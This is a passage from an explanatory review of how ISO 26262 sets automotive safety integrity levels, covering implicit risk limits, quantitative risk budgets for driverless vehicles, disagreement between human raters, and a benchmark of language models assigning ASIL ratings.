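| S3, E4, C3 | D | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ × 1 × 1 = 10⁻⁸ |
| S3, E4, C2 | C | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸ |
| S3, E3, C2, as in headlamp event (a) | B | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ |

The rows for ASIL D and C agree. The target for ASIL B is ten times stricter than the 10⁻⁶ that would match them. The check leaves out ASIL A, which has no hardware target, and software, which has no target rate. Schildbach adds that the published rates are generally too high for driverless vehicles to be acceptable, although systems developed under the standard eventually do far better than their targets.

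Werling and colleagues use the ASIL D target in the same way to estimate the order of magnitude of the risk that ISO 26262 accepts. They find it close to a limit based on minimum endogenous mortality, the natural death rate in the age group where it is lowest, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. The limit allows a technical system to add one twentieth of this rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. For someone who drives 400 hours a year, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

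### A risk limit that the standard never states

ISO 26262 never states this limit, so it has to be reconstructed. In *Risk Management Core* (2024, first appeared in 2023), Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues argue that the standard leaves both the acceptable risk and the size of the required reduction implicit. They also criticize it for merging risk reduction with integrity, which its parent standard, IEC 61508, keeps separate. Risk reduction is how much a safety measure helps when it works, and integrity is how likely it is to work. A single ASIL does not distinguish a dim backup lamp that almost never fails, which has high integrity but reduces the risk only a little, from a bright but unreliable one.

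Salem and colleagues accept that the implicit approach has worked for driver assistance. As long as the driver can override a system, the driver's ability serves as a rough reference for acceptable risk. Automated driving removes this reference, and a 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers of such systems to define their own acceptance criteria. Manufacturers therefore have to relate their explicit risk limit to the ASIL table, which contains only an implicit one.

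Werling and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they took human driving as their benchmark, so that switching on the system must lower the average risk. They identify three mismatches with the ASIL table:

- Human drivers are safer on some roads than on others, but the limit behind the table is constant.
- More hours of use a year generally raise the ASIL, although a comparison with human drivers does not depend on hours of use.
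- The table applies the same limit to each hazard, however many hazards there are, whereas the comparison depends on their sum.

One of their examples, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the two approaches can differ. In a traffic jam, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. This happens once every 50 hours, a collision is certain if the automated system does not react, and 10% of collisions are fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario below one per billion hours, the system may fail in at most one of every two million encounters. IEC 61508 has no level that strict, since its highest covers failure probabilities down to one in 100,000. The ISO 26262 classes are E2, C3 and S3, which give only ASIL B. At 300 hours of driving a year, the scenario occurs six times, which is in the unclear zone between E2 and E3. A rating of E3 would give ASIL C.

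Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could assign a failure rate to each ASIL and let developers set the acceptable risk separately, as IEC 61508 does.

### A risk budget for driverless vehicles

Warg and colleagues go further and propose replacing the HARA for automated driving systems. They have four objections to the existing procedure:

- The number of relevant situations is practically infinite unless the vehicle has a very narrow job, so nobody can show that the list is complete.
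- Exposure depends on the vehicle's own decisions, as Johansson and Sanfridson also argue, so analysts cannot treat it as a given.
- It is hard to define a hazard separately from the way the vehicle drives. If a fault limits braking to 4 m/s², a human driver who expects more may hit someone. An automated system that knows about the fault can slow down and leave more space.
- A single exposure class treats frequencies as the same everywhere, although snow depends on the season and pedestrians on the street. The vehicle could use local data instead, and a fixed class may make the design too cautious.

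Their alternative, the quantitative risk norm, starts from outcomes. Developers define consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For every consequence class *j*, the contributions of all incident types *k* must satisfy

*Σₖ fⱼₖ < Fⱼ*

where *fⱼₖ* is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*, and *Fⱼ* is the limit. Each incident type becomes a safety goal with a maximum frequency in place of an ASIL. The norm can also include near misses and damage to bodywork.

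Take an invented driverless shuttle with three incident types. All frequencies are per billion hours of operation.

| Incident type | Frequency | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 400 | 90% = 360 | 10% = 40 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 100 | 40% = 40 | 50% = 50 | 10% = 10 |
| Any other injury incident | 300 | 80% = 240 | 18% = 54 | 2% = 6 |
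| Total | 800 | 640 | 144 | 16 |
| Limit | none | 700 | 150 | 10 |

The shuttle meets the limits for injuries but not for deaths. Cutting the faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 100 to 30 would reduce deaths to 9 and lower the other totals. The safety goal would then be to keep these collisions below 30 per billion hours. Warg and colleagues warn that meeting the limits is not enough ethically. For example, it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children because those collisions are harder to prevent.

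This kind of budget covers software faults, hardware failures and sensor limitations together. It also avoids a weakness in how requirements inherit ASILs from safety goals. An ASIL A goal can lead to thousands of software requirements, each rated ASIL A, and the standard has no rule for adding up their chances of failure.

The list of incident types is complete by definition, because "any other" covers everything outside the first two rows. Showing that the shuttles meet the numerical limits is harder. To show with 95% confidence that faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists stay below 30 per billion hours, the shuttles would have to drive about 100 million hours without such a collision.

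Werling and colleagues reduce testing by measuring components separately. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data to reach the same estimate. But fog that blinds two sensors at once would make the estimate too low.

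Warg and colleagues deliberately leave the acceptable limits open because these depend on society, customers and the state of the art. They acknowledge that stating how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour is controversial, but argue that ISO 26262 already does so implicitly.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish injury data and an estimate of total driving hours to set limits on how often an automated vehicle may hit a pedestrian. It requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between impacts below 10 km/h, and ten times as long for each higher speed band, up to a billion hours above 40 km/h. On urban roads at 30 km/h, it assumes that a pedestrian gets in the way once every 100 hours, so no more than one in 1,000 such encounters may end in an impact below 10 km/h. Accident data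 can show how much harm people currently live with on the roads, but not whether they would accept the same from a driverless vehicle.

The most recent work applies the limits while the vehicle is driving. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vehicle can adapt its driving to its abilities and surroundings to meet limits on accidents, injuries and deaths. The approach was tested in a simulation in which a pedestrian may step into the road while another car follows behind. Braking harder helps the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the two risks have to be weighed together. A related poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, shows that the vehicle can brake harder when no car is following,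 which helps it avoid jaywalkers.

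## Whether different raters reach the same ASIL

The ASIL table always gives the same result for the same ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, so two teams that reach different ASILs for the same hazardous event must have rated at least one of the three differently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people or teams give the same rating to the same case. When it is low, the rigour of a system's development depends partly on who did the analysis.

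Khastgir and colleagues adopt a definition of reliability with three tests. The first is whether an analysis gives the same result when someone repeats it. The second is whether different teams agree when they use the same method and data. The third is whether different teams agree when they share only the scope and objectives and choose their own method and data. Two carmakers that separately analyse similar headlamps are closest to the third case.

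### A workshop with twelve practitioners

Khastgir and colleagues studied 12 practitioners from Europe and North America to test agreement between teams. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in technical committee discussions on ISO 26262, and four were development or systems engineers. Nine worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research.

The participants, in three groups of four, rated two hazardous events for the 25 km/h driverless pod described earlier. The pod had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. In the first event it travels into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the second it brakes unintentionally. In each of four rounds, the groups had 25 minutes to agree on ratings for both events. The organisers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderator at each table. Before the third round,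 they handed out written rules for severity and controllability and asked the participants not to question whether the rules were valid.

| Round | Written rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different results, up to two levels apart | Three different results, up to two levels apart |
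| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The groups disagreed most in round two, when one thought ordinary quality management (QM) was enough for the collision and the other two chose ASIL C. All three had rated its severity S3, so the difference came entirely from their ratings of exposure and controllability.

The rules did not help at first. The groups in round three had the same members as in round two, yet they reached three different results for each event. All three groups had previously rated the severity of the collision as S3, but two now rated it as S2.

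The groups agreed on ASIL A in round four only because their differences in rating the unintended braking cancelled out. Two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. ASIL A requires the three class numbers to add up to 7, so the third group's exposure and controllability numbers must have added up to one less than the other groups'.

Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability. Each group gave the same exposure ratings in rounds two and three, which suggests some consistency within a group, although its members had discussed the same events only minutes earlier. Disagreement about controllability increased for both events once the groups had the rules.

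### Why the groups disagreed

All three groups blamed their members' different perspectives. One group attributed these to differences in experience and earlier training in the rating procedure. Another said that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and that they needed to know where the pod would operate. A busy town centre and a quiet business park could reasonably lead to different exposure ratings.

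The event descriptions left out many details. For example, "Pod travels into pedestrian / cyclist" gives no speed for either party, but the severity class is one higher for hitting a walking pedestrian than for hitting a nearly stationary one. Two groups could therefore apply the same rule correctly and reach different severity classes because they imagined different accidents.

The controllability rules sometimes give C0 to a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h but C1 to a slower one, even though the slower pod should be easier to stop. Participants who noticed this had to choose between following the table and their own judgement.

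Two of the three groups thought the rules made the analysis more objective, though they wanted examples and more context. The third disagreed because the rules were themselves open to interpretation. Khastgir and colleagues replied that they had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side. They said participants had filled the gaps with their own assumptions. They planned to add context, worked examples and rules for exposure, and to keep revising the rules until ratings fully converged.

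Raters could all agree and still be wrong. If they all used a table that underrates side impacts, they would all assign those impacts a severity class that was too low. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test the validity of their rules.

### How much weight the workshop can bear

Three groups are too few to estimate how often teams disagree in industry. Real projects also start from a detailed item definition, allow more than 25 minutes and usually include a review. The pod had no driver, which makes controllability unusually hard to rate. The workshop therefore probably overstates the disagreement that would remain at the end of a real project on a familiar system. Still, it shows that experienced people can read the same class definitions and reach ratings as far apart as QM and ASIL C.

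The evidence that rules reduce disagreement is weaker. For the collision, the largest gap between groups was two levels in round one, three in round two, and two in each of the rounds with rules. For unintended braking, the largest gaps in rounds one to four were two, one, two and zero levels. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a single result in round four. By then the participants had discussed the same two events three times and changed tables twice, so opinions could have spread between groups even without the rules. A comparison group that continued without rules would have helped separate the two explanations.

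Khastgir and colleagues considered having a second team check the first team's assumptions, but thought this would take too much time and too many people for the car industry. Although they planned further workshops and the paper has about 60 citations, no replication seems to have appeared.

### Cost pressure

Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to keep development costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. Krisper estimates that going from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, which would make this bias plausible. An engineer who hesitates between C2 and C3 has a reason to choose C2, even though the standard requires the higher class in cases of reasonable doubt.

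The workshop could not test this, because nobody there had to pay for developing the pod. Schranner and colleagues quote the remark from the same paper and add no new evidence. A test would have engineers rate identical events, with only some of the engineers responsible for the budget.

### Ratings by students and by simulation

An earlier study found much better results, but it measured something different. In *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016) asked eight master's students with one to four years of part-time industry experience to analyse an electronic steering lock. The researchers compared the students' answers with an existing expert analysis, and a senior safety engineer judged any that differed.

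Working alone, the students got 84.3% of the fields right in the step that covers severity, exposure and controllability. Five got all eight fields right, one got seven, one got four and one got three. Teams of four scored 87.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The students had just had a lecture on the procedure, were working on a familiar kind of system, and had examples of each class. The study shows that most beginners can learn to reproduce an expert's ratings in these conditions, but not whether a second group of experts would have given the same ratings.

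Another approach is to replace some of the judgement with measurements. *Impact Speed and Injury Risk* (Yamaguchi and Katsumata, 2013) uses American crash data to relate impact speed to injury, as a reference for setting the boundaries between severity classes. *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) simulates the accident. Sini and Violante proposed this partly in response to the workshop's findings and adapted the workshop's severity rules.

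Their example was automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver does not react to an obstacle. They switched the system off without warning in 12 standard test scenarios, with a simulated driver who never braked. The speed difference at impact determined severity, and the time between the start of the danger and the crash determined controllability. They could not get the exposure rating from simulation, so they set it to E4 by hand in every case. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B, three QM, one ASIL A and one ASIL D.

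Anyone who runs the same simulation with the same thresholds should get the same ratings, but people still have to choose the thresholds. In one scenario rated ASIL B, the crash came after 4.3 seconds, just past the four seconds needed for C1. If the threshold had been five seconds, the scenario would have been rated C2 and ASIL C.

Raters also have to decide which simulation results to count. In the ASIL D scenario, two cars travel at 50 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes hard. Sini and Violante treated this as predictable misuse by the driver, excluded it and gave the safety goal ASIL B. But following too closely is the standard's example of foreseeable misuse, which a HARA must include. Since a safety goal takes the highest ASIL of its hazardous events, the simulation results suggest ASIL D for this goal.

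In a separate analysis of emergency braking, *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) assigns ASIL D to a failure to brake when the car is about to hit a pedestrian or another road user. ASIL D requires S3, E4 and C3, whereas all seven of the simulated ASIL B scenarios were rated S3, E4 and C1. The comparison is imperfect because the two analyses covered different accidents. But the ratings differ only in controllability, and that difference depends largely on whether the analyst expects the driver to brake when the system does not.

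### Language models as raters

Language models can also produce ratings quickly, and every team could in principle use the same one. In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues published *SAFARI*, the first large test of this approach. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs, all about unintended drive force or torque, such as a car that accelerates without a command. The cases vary in features such as the road, weather, speeds and distance to other road users. The highest ASIL among them is C.

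Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a new case to rate. A second run of each model asked for written reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting), making 18 configurations.

The main score is macro-F1, which prevents a common class from hiding failures on rare ones. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers in that class that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases in that class that the model finds. These combine into

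*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

and macro-F1 is the plain average over all classes. Suppose 100 cases consist of 80 QM, 10 A, 6 B and 4 C. A model that always answers QM is right 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for QM and zero for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22.

GPT-5.5 without written reasoning had the best ASIL score in the benchmark, 0.261. As a comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program with a few fixed rules. For example, it assigns S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and it rates controllability as either C0 or C2.

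| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules' macro-F1 | Configurations the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

Controllability was the models' weakest rating, and a program that never even considers C1 or C3 beat most of them at it.

Models often did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for ASIL C cases alone it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. These errors are the most worrying because a QM rating removes the safety requirements altogether. Accuracy can hide them because the dataset's labels lean heavily towards QM. For example, one Qwen model's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning.

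Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the models are better at exploring hazards than at rating them. Nearly all configurations scored above 0.85 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the hazardous event unfolds was 0.200. In one case the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, both of which affect whether the driver can stop.

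The models had only three examples to learn from, and training on more of the dataset's 1,600 training cases might improve their ratings. Stronger models than these nine have come out since, but SAFARI results for them do not yet seem to be public.

### Agreement with experts is not accident risk

In one SAFARI case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at an urban junction when the fault occurs, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model output the same severity and exposure ratings but C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. Wu and colleagues count this as an error because the driver has enough distance to react.

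A rough calculation supports them. If the car stays at 40 km/h while the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, about 16 m remain. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 3.8 m/s², which ordinary brakes can manage on a dry road. But the fault may speed the car up while the driver reacts, and the brakes may then have to work against the engine. The case also does not demonstrate the 99% success rate that C1 requires. If the true rate were 95%, the correct result would be C2 and ASIL C, and both the experts and the model would be wrong. The benchmark has no accident data to show which rating is correct, so it measures only how closely a model matches the experts.

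Those experts seem to agree far more than the workshop groups did. Two functional safety engineers independently reviewed every SAFARI case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer then settled the rest. However, they were reviewing ratings that earlier project teams had made. A reviewer who would have chosen C2 may accept a C1 that looks defensible, and two reviewers who do this will agree with each other. They had also trained together on difficult cases, and the 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings.

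Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. If two reviewers each called 80% of cases QM and 20% ASIL A at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this invented example, 90% agreement would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Wu and colleagues report only the raw percentage.

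The difference between reviewing and rating afresh also matters when a language model writes the first draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis adopt its view of the problem and spend most of their effort checking what is there. The paper is theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70% for that share of effort is an estimate. It proposes, among other remedies, that people and the AI work separately and then compare results. This would also reveal disagreements that a review might hide. Siddique accepts some such disagreement, since experienced engineers can have legitimate reasons to analyse the same system differently.

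Abbaspour and colleagues used the arrangement that Siddique warns about, in which a generative AI tool proposes hazards and ratings and safety engineers correct them. A group of four engineers finished in 20 hours with the tool, while another group of four took 100 hours without it and found fewer hazards. The study did not compare the two groups' severity, exposure and controllability ratings, so it is unclear whether the group with the tool saved time by exercising less independent judgement.
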